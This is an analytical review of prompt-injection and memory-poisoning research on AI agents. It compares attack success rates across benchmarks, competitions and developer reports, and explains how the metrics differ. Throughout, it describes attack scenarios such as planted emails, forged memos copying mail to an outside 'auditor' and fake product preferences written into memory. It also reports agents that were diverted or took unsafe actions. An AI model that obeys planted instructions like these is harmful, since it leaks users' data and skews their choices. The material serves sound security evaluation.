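Many tests follow the design of *AgentDojo* (2024), which had 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases when it came out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's task, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. For example, the user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, but one of the emails contains an instruction to send calendar entries to an outside server.

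A run goes like this:

1. The agent receives the user's task and starts calling its tools.
2. One tool returns a result containing the planted text, in a place a stranger could have written to, such as the body of an email.
3. When the agent stops, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance whether money has moved.
4. Another check establishes whether the agent completed the user's task.

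The last check is needed because an agent that does nothing would never obey an attacker. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task directly, as if the user had requested it. If the agent fails at the task even then, its failure to complete it during an attack isn't evidence that it resisted.

Most benchmarks count actions, because a program can easily check whether an email was sent but not whether a summary was too favorable to the Alder. The rates they report therefore don't apply to the mildest form of the kettle line.

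### WASP and the agents that got lost

AgentDojo's tools are simulated. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) instead tests agents that click through real pages, using working copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker can post an issue or a comment, as any user could, but can't change the page's layout. The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the account. Each goal is tested with two easy user tasks and two ways of planting the instruction, which makes 84 tests per agent.

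WASP adds a third check to the usual two. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the planted text diverted it from the user's task, even if it never reached the attacker's goal. (The paper calls the share of attacks that did reach the goal "end-to-end". In the terms used here that is the attack success rate, since no memory is involved.)

The planted text diverted an agent running OpenAI's o1 in 85.7% of tests, but the agent met the attacker's goal in only 16.7%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 53.6% and 3.6%. The researchers call this gap "security through incompetence". When they reviewed one agent's actions by hand, they found that it sometimes returned to the user's task but often clicked on something irrelevant.

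An attack success rate of zero can be misleading. An agent running GPT-4o-mini never completed the attacker's goal, but the planted text diverted it in more than half the tests, and it finished only 30% of the user's own easy tasks. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which reworks WASP, raises the related problem that an agent may appear to resist an injection only because following it takes too much work.

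WASP's attack texts were fixed and took little effort to write. Most assumed that the attacker knew what the user had asked for. In tests where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system prompt warned against following instructions on web pages, removing that knowledge reduced the rate at which the model was diverted from 50% to 32%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The distinction between a diverted agent and a completed attack still matters, because a more capable agent is more likely to complete the attack once diverted.

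### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which people attacked 22 models for prize money and could change their wording after every failure. The competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants could attack through the chat as well as through planted text, so the results mix direct and indirect injection.

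The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and UK and US government institutes, tested only attacks through planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

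Participants had advantages that a real attacker would seldom have. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls a marketing email. The attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

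That is fair regarding the attackers' knowledge, but other features of the competition lowered the rates. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the check on the answer. The rate also counts any attempt that participants didn't submit for judging as a failure. However, the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models, which may have made them easier to attack. They also tested models in prepared conversations, not finished products with all their safeguards.

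In the same data, attack success rates are much higher when counted by scenario than by attempt. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one succeeded in all 37. A company deciding whether an agent may handle invoices might care more about the rate per scenario, because an attacker only has to find one text that works.

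Gray Swan has repeated the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty for planted-text attacks on agents in production, which should be closer to the conditions users face.

### Developers' own figures

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that accompanies the model, includes test results on a benchmark from Gray Swan. According to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the benchmark consists of 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with up to 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure after 15 attempts was 20.0%.

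Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 3.7% for the model without product safeguards. The smaller Sonnet 5 had a lower rate of 0.93%. With Auto Mode, which scans incoming material for instructions and blocks dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, if each scenario counts as one independent trial. The test probably included several attempts per scenario, since 3.7% of 129 isn't a whole number. That would lower the limit somewhat, but not in proportion to the number of attempts, because repeated attempts in one scenario are similar. Neither account explains whether the attackers could revise their texts after seeing Auto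 Mode block them.

OpenAI trained a language model, GPT-Red, to write injections, observe the target's response and try again. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of the Arena, using scenarios it had not trained on, and found a successful attack in 84% of them. Human testers succeeded in a small share of the same scenarios. The 84% is a rate per scenario after repeated tries, so it is more comparable to the 35% for Opus 4.5 than to the 0.5%.

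OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models score so well on common robustness tests that the tests no longer separate them. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 97% of attacks on several tests of indirect injection. The 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison is consistent with this result because it is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt, or 98.5% robustness.

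Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's newest figures, which put GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The second figure implies that almost 3% of the indirect attacks worked. That is higher than the 0.2% for Opus 5, but the two rates can't be used to rank the models because each developer chooses which attacks to report.

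PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models, including Google's newest, on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company claims that it is the only known benchmark to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such risks, so it has an interest in that claim. If the claim is right, the zeros that Gemini 4 Carbon scored elsewhere depended on which attacks the testers tried.

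### The same model in different software

A web agent's harness is the application around its model. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put seven models into six open-source harnesses and gave each combination 158 tests with fixed planted texts, along with other kinds of attack. Averaged over the models, the success rate of the planted texts ranged from 8.0% in Skyvern 1.0 to 49.4% in SeeAct.

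The researchers paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task. If an agent failed at both, they concluded that it couldn't do the task and left the case out. This avoids the problem in WASP, but it also raises the attack success rate. Suppose an agent falls for 20 attacks out of 100 and fails both versions of the task in 40 other cases. The rate would usually be 20%, but leaving out those 40 cases makes it 20 out of 60, or 33%.

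The researchers also included control pages with no planted text. In SeeAct, agents took the unsafe action in 50.0% of these controls, compared with 49.4% of the tests with an explicit attack. In one case, a form for choosing a course included a credit-card field, and the agent filled it in. The researchers' explanation is that a crude injection sometimes alerts the model, while an out-of-place form field doesn't. For SeeAct, the planted instructions apparently added nothing, and much of the "injection" rate reflects the agent doing whatever a page seems to expect. A benchmark without such controls can't distinguish this behavior from the effect of an injection.

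*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that earlier work on browser agents concentrated on prompt injection and overlooked the tricks that websites have long used on people. It lists 20 attacks, 18 of which the researchers implemented. They tried 14 on four major models from several vendors, and these attacks worked across the models. Ten of the threats are old web threats that reappear, often in a stronger form, when an agent does the browsing. The study is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to one vendor, but a list of working attacks doesn't show how often each one succeeds.

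Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial agents with their default settings. Planted text succeeded in 16.7% of the counted cases against Claude Computer Use, running Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 14.3% against Gemini Computer Use, running Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both rates are much higher than those for Opus 5, but the models are smaller, the software is different, and the test excludes cases where an agent failed through lack of skill.

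### What happens over many attempts

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A success rate that sounds negligible may therefore matter, especially when an attacker can easily try again.

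Real attempts are not independent, however, partly because situations differ. Suppose the 1% is an average, and the attacker has a 10% chance in one situation out of ten and no chance in the rest. Someone who makes all hundred attempts in one randomly chosen situation will succeed at least once about 10% of the time, rather than 63%, because in nine situations out of ten every attempt fails.

The published data show this effect. For Opus 5, a success rate of 0.2% per attempt would give about 3.0% after 15 independent attempts, but the reported figure is 2.0%. The gap is wider for Opus 4.5 in the Arena. If participants had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, and every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in 13. Their uneven effort probably accounts for part of the difference, but some scenarios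 also seem to have been much harder than others.

A person who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, so a success rate measured with fixed texts may understate what a persistent attacker would achieve in a hundred attempts. In the Arena, successes against several models began to come faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found reusable methods.

Reuse also makes the totals hard to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successes from one participant across 21 scenarios and nine models, which arguably count as one discovery. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition on AgentDojo tasks that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, so competitors had a reason to resubmit a working prompt with a few words removed. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*,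 warns that a large collection of attacks may include many repeats of the same one.

With a planted web page, by contrast, every visitor's assistant reads the same words. If a hundred people open the kettle page and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of successes is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. But the page may affect nobody, or many people at once if its wording happens to work on a popular assistant. Chance still plays some part, because when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, some failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

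So 63% is probably too high for an attacker who repeats one text in one situation, and may be too low for an attacker who learns from each failure or can choose among many targets.

### Which rates can be compared

Claude Opus 4.5 gave way to 0.5% of attempts in the Arena and to 36.0% of the planted-text tests in *Harness Matters*. It is the same model, and the lower rate comes from the test in which skilled people could adapt their attacks. The main tests differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

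| Test | Who ran it | Size | Could attackers revise the text? | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | Evtimov and colleagues, mostly at Meta | 84 tests per agent | No | Agents, some with a warning in the system prompt | 0–17% of tests |
| Arena | Gray Swan and partners | 271,588 attempts | Yes | Models, most without extended reasoning | 0.5–8.5% of attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 | Anthropic published it | 1,130 attacks | Apparently not | The model without product safeguards | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% for 15 |
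| Browser test, Opus 5 | Anthropic | 129 scenarios | Not stated | The model with and without Auto Mode | 0% with, 3.7% without |
| GPT-Red on a copy of the Arena | OpenAI | Scenarios kept out of its training | Yes, automatically | GPT-5.1 | 84% of scenarios |
| *Harness Matters* | Wu and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University | 158 planted-text tests per agent | No | Complete agents with default settings | 8–49% open-source, 14% and 17% commercial |

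Some comparisons are invalid because the rates measure different things. GPT-Red's 84% is a share of scenarios and the Arena's 8.5% is a share of attempts, so they don't show that the machine was ten times better than people. The definition of success also varies. In the AgentDojo competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, while the automated attacks in the same paper only had to achieve the attacker's.

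The tests also vary in how harmful the injected task is. Filling in a stray form field is easier for an agent, and less obviously wrong, than deleting a project. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark of seriously harmful actions and badly on one of minor ones. Khodayari and colleagues' 3.9% figure comes from models that only had to write summaries.

Tests in which the user is the attacker measure something different from injection. Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted to each refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. Someone who plants text in a web page usually can't hold such a conversation, so the 73% doesn't apply to planted text.

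The most reliable comparisons change one thing and keep the rest the same, as when Anthropic ran the same browser scenarios with and without Auto Mode. Comparing successive models on one benchmark is less reliable. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But Gray Swan gave developers the Arena attacks on their own models to help them improve, and OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks. A newer model may therefore do better partly because it has learned to resist that style of attack, and the improvement might be smaller against a different style.

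## Controlled tests of memory poisoning across sessions

A controlled test of memory poisoning needs at least two sessions. In the first, the assistant does a task that involves reading a page with planted text, and the researchers check whether the text has reached its memory. They then discard the context and give the assistant a new request in a later session. If it now does what the attacker wanted, the instruction normally came from memory, because the page is no longer in the context.

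### What the papers count

Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of attempts that put planted content into memory. That is a write rate in this report's terms, since nothing has happened to the user at that point. Their "retrieval success rate" (RSR) is the share of stored notes that change the agent's behaviour in the next session, so it covers both retrieval and use. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, use RSR for retrieval alone.

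The abbreviation AUR also has different meanings in different papers. Pulipaka and colleagues use it for a use rate, which counts only sessions where the planted note is already in the context. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an end-to-end rate. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) instead reports an "attack success rate", which is the rate at which the agent actually sent an email to the attacker.

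| Paper | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Use rate | End-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | "Attack success rate" | Combined with use | "Retrieval success rate" covers both stages | Not reported, but the two published rates can be multiplied |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | "Injection rate" | "Retrieval rate" | "Adversarial usage rate" | Reported under that name |
| Yang and colleagues | "Insertion success rate" | "Retrieval success rate" | Reach given retrieval | "Task-level behavioral reach" |
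| Zang and colleagues | "Write success rate" | "Retrieval success rate" | Not reported | "Attack utilization rate" |
| Leong | "Stored" | Not a headline figure | Not a headline figure | "Attack success rate" |

Even within a column, some rates use stricter criteria than others. Pulipaka and colleagues count a write only if the stored note keeps the attacker's meaning, while Yang and colleagues also accept a fragment of it. Zang and colleagues count a retrieval if any memory derived from the planted text comes back, even if the assistant dropped the payload when it wrote the memory.

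### How often planted text reaches memory

Dash and colleagues built 3,240 test cases from their six types of attack, covering tasks such as handling email, browsing the web and running scripts. They ran the cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The average write rate was 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes.

The agents differed most on plausible false facts, which contain no command. OpenClaw stored 8.33% of them and Hermes 64.50%. At those rates, a web page's false claim that the Alder's rivals had been recalled would seldom get into OpenClaw's memory but would often get into Hermes's. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes's looser rules on what to save. Hermes also condenses its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, less than a page of print, so an attacker can easily trigger the summarising step.

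The wording of the payload can matter as much as the agent. Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 test cases, each pairing a realistic document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with an attacker's goal. In 500 cases the goal was to plant a false preference or belief about the user, such as a favourite brand of drink. In the other 200 it was to trigger an action, such as uploading every exported file to an outside server. They compared a simple payload, a fake user review added to the document, with a reusable template that they had refined through automated search.

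| Model | Fake review, false preference | Refined template, false preference | The same, with a separate memory manager | Refined template, agent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% |
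| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% |

The table shows write rates. In every column except the fourth, the model wrote its own notes with a memory tool. With the fake review, GPT-5.5 has one of the lowest rates and DeepSeek V4-Pro has the highest. With the refined template, GPT-5.5 has the highest rate of all. A low write rate against one payload is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist another.

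The write rate also depends on the memory set-up. GPT-5.5's write rate fell when Pulipaka and colleagues moved it into set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, which present documents and describe the memory tool differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed comparatively resistant to the action goals even in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its training also helps. Commercial manipulation, the category the kettle belongs to, was among the easiest kinds of goal to plant.

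Leong tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with a single attack. A forged compliance memo instructed the agent to copy all outgoing email to an outside "auditor". Seventeen of the models stored the auditor's address in every run. The setup favored the attack, because in the first session the user had asked the agent to find compliance rules and save them. Two of the three documents in the collection were also hostile, so the agent was very likely to find the memo. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a page that an assistant reads in passing would poison its memory.

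The study is more useful for showing how easily a test can miscount memory writes. Gemini 3.7 Flash called the memory tool in six of ten runs but never stored the attacker's address. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes stored it, but only in warnings about the memo. A test that counted tool calls, or searched the memory for the address, would have recorded these as successful attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 saved nothing, and in eight of ten runs it said it would not save the rule.

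### Whether the later request is related

A stored note has no effect until a later session loads it. To test this stage, Pulipaka and colleagues mixed the planted notes for 400 of their goals with harmless memories and started new sessions. Only half the new requests were on the same subject as the planted note. A separate model chose which memories to load.

| Kind of planted note | Rate | Related request | Unrelated request |
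|---|---|---|---|
| False preference or belief | Retrieval | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| False preference or belief | Use, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent action | Retrieval | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent action | Use, once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |

The ranges cover the six models. The paper's introduction calls the 60–89% a retrieval rate, but its results table lists it as a use rate. The relation between note and request matters more than the choice of model. A note that the user prefers the Alder almost always comes up when the user asks about kettles, and almost never when they ask about tax.

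Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that planted notes work best when they resemble useful background, such as a preference or a routine, because the model can then follow the note while appearing to do what the user asked. Recommending a kettle fits that description well, since the user wanted a suggestion and receives a reasonable one.

In products that load every stored note, such as ChatGPT, an unrelated request is safe only if the model ignores the planted note. The model nearly always ignored notes that planted false preferences, but it followed notes that called for agent actions in up to 17% of sessions. That rate may be too high for an agent with access to a mailbox.

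Even a related request may give the agent no occasion to act on the note. In Leong's last session, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent anything to the attacker in 40 runs each, although the attacker's address was in memory in 40, 33 and 31 of those runs, respectively. This may not show that the models resisted the note once it was in memory, because they sent only one email to anyone in all 120 runs. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no project news.

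Leong then ran a small follow-up in which the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email. GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6, which shows that the first result was due to the task rather than the models. Most of the 29 models had only ten runs each, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, and models with middling results can't be reliably ranked.

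Two other results of zero successful attacks in the same project were caused by faults in the test. An early screening found no successful attack in 210 runs because the document collection the agents searched did not contain the hostile memo. Later, a programming error saved only the name of each note and discarded its content. GPT-5.1 sent data to the attacker in none of ten runs with the error and in all ten without it. A claim that a model resists memory poisoning therefore needs evidence that the planted text could have reached every stage.

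### Multiplying the stages

Dash and colleagues report the two halves of the chain separately, and multiplying them gives an end-to-end rate. On OpenClaw, explicit commands entered memory in 18.25% of attempts, and 44.23% of those notes changed what the agent did in the next session:

0.1825 × 0.4423 ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

On Hermes the same calculation is 0.4267 × 0.8633 ≈ 0.37, or about 37%. The other types of attack give these results:

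| Type of attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: effect if written | OpenClaw: end to end | Hermes: written | Hermes: effect if written | Hermes: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 37% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70% |
| Repeated claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 60% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27% |
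| Invented past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 4% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26% |
| Poisoned procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36% |

On OpenClaw, conditional commands, which wait for the user to answer "yes", were written to memory almost four times as often as explicit ones. But few of the conditional notes had any later effect, so the two attacks had nearly equal end-to-end success rates. Write rates alone are therefore a misleading guide to which attack is the main danger.

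The gap between the agents is widest for plausible false facts, where attacks succeeded in one attempt in 200 on OpenClaw and more than one in four on Hermes. In this test, how the agent saved and loaded memory determined whether such facts were a serious or negligible risk.

These figures come from tests on one model, with payloads that nobody had adapted to it. For web pages, emails and Slack messages, the researchers pasted the planted text into the prompt in a block labelled as untrusted. A real page arrives through a tool and usually has no such label, so the label may have lowered the rates. Dash and colleagues also don't report how often the agents would have behaved the same way without a planted note in memory.

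Pulipaka and colleagues themselves combined the three stages into an end-to-end rate. When the later request was related to the note, this rate was 41.0–73.9% for false preferences and 3.0–66.0% for agent actions, depending on the model. When the request was unrelated, it was at most 1% for false preferences and 5% for agent actions.

Their stage rates also show that a write rate can be misleading on its own. For a false preference and a related request, the product of the stage rates is 0.994 × 0.94 × 0.42 ≈ 39% for GPT-5.4 and 0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69 ≈ 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 stored nearly all the attackers' notes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored under two thirds, but the overall rates are about equal because GPT-5.4 more often ignored a note once it was loaded. For agent actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 does far better because it hardly ever stored such notes.

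Multiplying the rates this way gives only an estimate. For GPT-5.4 and agent actions, it gives about 79%, well above the highest rate in the paper. The researchers measured retrieval and use on a sample of the goals, and put the notes in memory whether or not each model would have written them. If the notes a model is most likely to write differ from those it is most likely to use, the estimate will be inaccurate.

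Zang and colleagues found direct evidence that the stages interfere with each other. In four earlier attacks, rewording the planted text so that later searches would find it reduced the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. In a separate comparison, text placed straight into memory came up in 93.1% of later searches, but in 77.9% once the memory system had rewritten it. Multiplying a write rate from one paper by a retrieval rate from another would miss both effects.

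### How the memory system changes the risk

OpenClaw and Hermes ran the same model, so the difference between them must come from the software, and part of it comes from how each retrieves notes. Hermes reloads its notes automatically, so its average of 64.70% for later effect is close to the rate at which the model acts on a note once it is loaded. The sessions behind OpenClaw's 17.40% include some in which the model never searched its memory, and the published figures don't separate those from sessions in which it found the note and ignored it.

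Dash and colleagues compared two agents and concluded that agents which write and retrieve more freely are "proportionally easier to poison". Two agents are too few to establish a proportion, and these two differ in many other ways. Yang and colleagues provide a better comparison because they attached five memory systems to the same agent and gave it the same tasks.

Their benchmark combines AgentDojo's tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, usually reads one piece of planted text in its first session and then does ordinary work. The attacker's goals include getting the agent to recommend a particular hotel, send an email or transfer ten dollars. The table covers the 93 sequences in which all the tasks belong to one area, such as banking or travel, and the memory starts out empty. Its last two columns give the share of later tasks in which the agent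 did what the attacker wanted, before and after the researchers refined the payload for each memory system.

| Memory system | What it gives the agent | Written | Later tasks with planted text in the context | Later tasks affected, first payload | Later tasks affected, refined payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on whole sessions, with linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | Facts, with the original records they came from | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
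| Letta | A core memory that is always loaded, plus search results | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | Facts about how things are related | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Four of the five systems stored at least part of the payload almost every time, and they differed mainly in what they retrieved. Graphiti keeps a record of each session but returns only the facts it has extracted. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored record contained the payload word for word, but the returned facts omitted it. When a harmless fact matches the user's request, Memora can return the payload too, because it supplies the fact together with the session record it came from.

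Extraction also gives Mem0 some protection, because reducing a session to short facts may discard the instruction. This protection is weaker against an attacker who knows about it. With the refined payloads, Mem0's write rate rose from 61% to 77% and its share of affected tasks more than doubled. Graphiti's results barely changed, and it also had the lowest share of affected tasks when the researchers tried the same payloads on three other models.

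Once planted text is in the context, whether the agent acts on it still depends on the model. With GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, Letta loaded the planted text in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Letta loaded it in 72% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 46%.

Making memory safer may also make it less useful. Yang and colleagues tested how well each system could answer a question about earlier harmless conversations. A-MEM and Memora, the two systems in which planted text came up most often, did best, with 77% and 75% correct. This supports the view that more useful memory tends to be more exposed, but the pattern is not strict. Graphiti came third with 70%, and Mem0 came last with 64%, even though planted text had come up more often in Mem0 than in Graphiti.

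### One planted text and many later tasks

Dash and colleagues used a single follow-up session, which can't show how a planted note behaves over weeks of work. In the long sequences, planted notes often multiplied. When an agent acts on a note, the memory system saves a record of the action, and later sessions can retrieve that record in addition to the original. With A-MEM and the refined payloads, about 63% of the sessions in which planted text came up involved such a record. Deleting the original note would therefore not always end the attack. The model may also treat several notes that agree as an established practice.

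The long sequences also allow a comparison with ordinary prompt injection. With the first payloads, the agent obeyed the planted text in 21–25% of the sessions in which it read that text, a higher rate than in later tasks on every memory system. With the refined payloads, the agent obeyed more often in later tasks on all five systems. On A-MEM, it obeyed immediately in 19% of cases but in 44% of later tasks. If testing had stopped after the first session, the refined payload would have seemed slightly weaker than the original, although it did far more damage over the whole sequence.

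In a more realistic condition, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations, some 500 messages in total, and then gave the agent a mixture of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The refined payloads affected 0–5% of later tasks, compared with 9–46% before.

At least part of the fall came from the change in tasks rather than the fuller memory. The 9–46% comes from sequences in a single area, where nearly every later task resembles the one with the planted text. The researchers also ran the mixed tasks with an empty memory, which helps separate the two causes. For A-MEM and Memora, the use rate in the mixed tasks was just above 10% with or without the earlier conversations, compared with 47% and 32% in the single-area sequences. The change of subject had therefore already weakened the attack considerably. Adding the earlier conversations then reduced retrieval,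 because the planted note had to compete with more stored text.

Existing memories weakened the attack most clearly in Letta. In mixed tasks with an empty memory, Letta brought up the planted text in 56% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in roughly 15%. With the earlier conversations already in memory, those figures fell to 8% and zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core memory, which is always loaded.

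A low rate per task can still mean that many users are affected at some point. With Memora and a full memory, the agent acted on the planted text in 5% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of the sequences. The rate per task over all subjects is irrelevant to a promoter who wants the Alder praised whenever kettles come up, and an attacker who needs one bank transfer has to succeed only once.

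Zang and colleagues found a much smaller effect of memory size. With 3,000 harmless memories stored, their attack still succeeded end to end in 59–69% of cases. The most likely reason for the difference is again the subject of the later request. Zang and colleagues always asked about the area the attacker had prepared for, while most of the mixed tasks were unrelated to the planted text. A large memory seems to protect users well from planted notes on other subjects, but rather poorly from a note on the subject they ask about.

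The end-to-end rate also depended on how much the assistant read at once. It fell from 71–76% to 47–52% when the planted text was one of ten items a tool returned, instead of the only one. Loading one memory per request instead of five lowered it to 34–39%.

### MINJA, and attacks on unfamiliar systems

MINJA, from 2025, was one of the first attacks to draw attention to memory poisoning, and Leong reports that it had high success rates against open-source models. The attacker plants records through ordinary user queries, so the attack requires a memory shared with the victim, as Zang and colleagues point out. Consumer assistants generally keep a separate memory for each user, so MINJA's original results don't apply to someone who reads a web page.

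Zang and colleagues adapted MINJA's method of writing records but delivered the text through outside content. The text reached memory in 58.3% of attempts and achieved the attacker's aim in 48.2%. This suggests that the method does not depend on shared memory, although the study was not a replication of MINJA because it used a different route and different memory systems.

Most of their study concerns a stronger attack, which they refined on their own copies of agents and then tried on others. They tested it on 300 tasks, using combinations of three agent frameworks and four memory systems. Each memory held 1,000 harmless items, including the correct answers to the later questions. When they tested the attack on the same combination they had refined it on, 76.1% of attempts reached memory and 73.4% succeeded end to end. Without any planted text, the agents did what the attacker wanted in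 only 0.35% of cases.

The end-to-end rate was still 58–64% when the framework, memory system and models were all new to the attackers. This condition is more realistic, because an attacker who publishes a page can't know which assistant will read it. The result also means that a company can't rely on an unusual memory system for protection. However, the frameworks and memory systems were open source, and developers of commercial assistants may have added protections that these lack.

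### Live products, real users and links

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. The planted note reached memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The researchers chose the 25 from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that laboratory success carries over to the real websites, but they don't measure how often an ordinary attempt would store a note. In the laboratory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stored only 6.5% of the action notes. The website test also covered only the first stage, without a later session to show whether the note had any effect.

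The main experiments in all five papers use prepared requests instead of real users, so nobody can notice a message that the memory has changed, look through the saved notes, or question why the assistant keeps suggesting the same product. If half of all users noticed and deleted a planted note before it took effect, the 41.0–73.9% that Pulipaka and colleagues report for false preferences would fall to about 21–37%. The real share of users who would do this could be much smaller or larger than half. It probably depends on how prominently a product announces changes to memory and how odd the note looks. A note such as "prefers the Alder kettle" looks less odd than an instruction to copy emails to a stranger.

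The tests also begin with the assistant already reading a hostile page, so their rates don't measure how often that happens. Researchers can start the later session right away, but in practice months may pass before it. In that time, the assistant may revise or drop its notes, and the user may contradict them.

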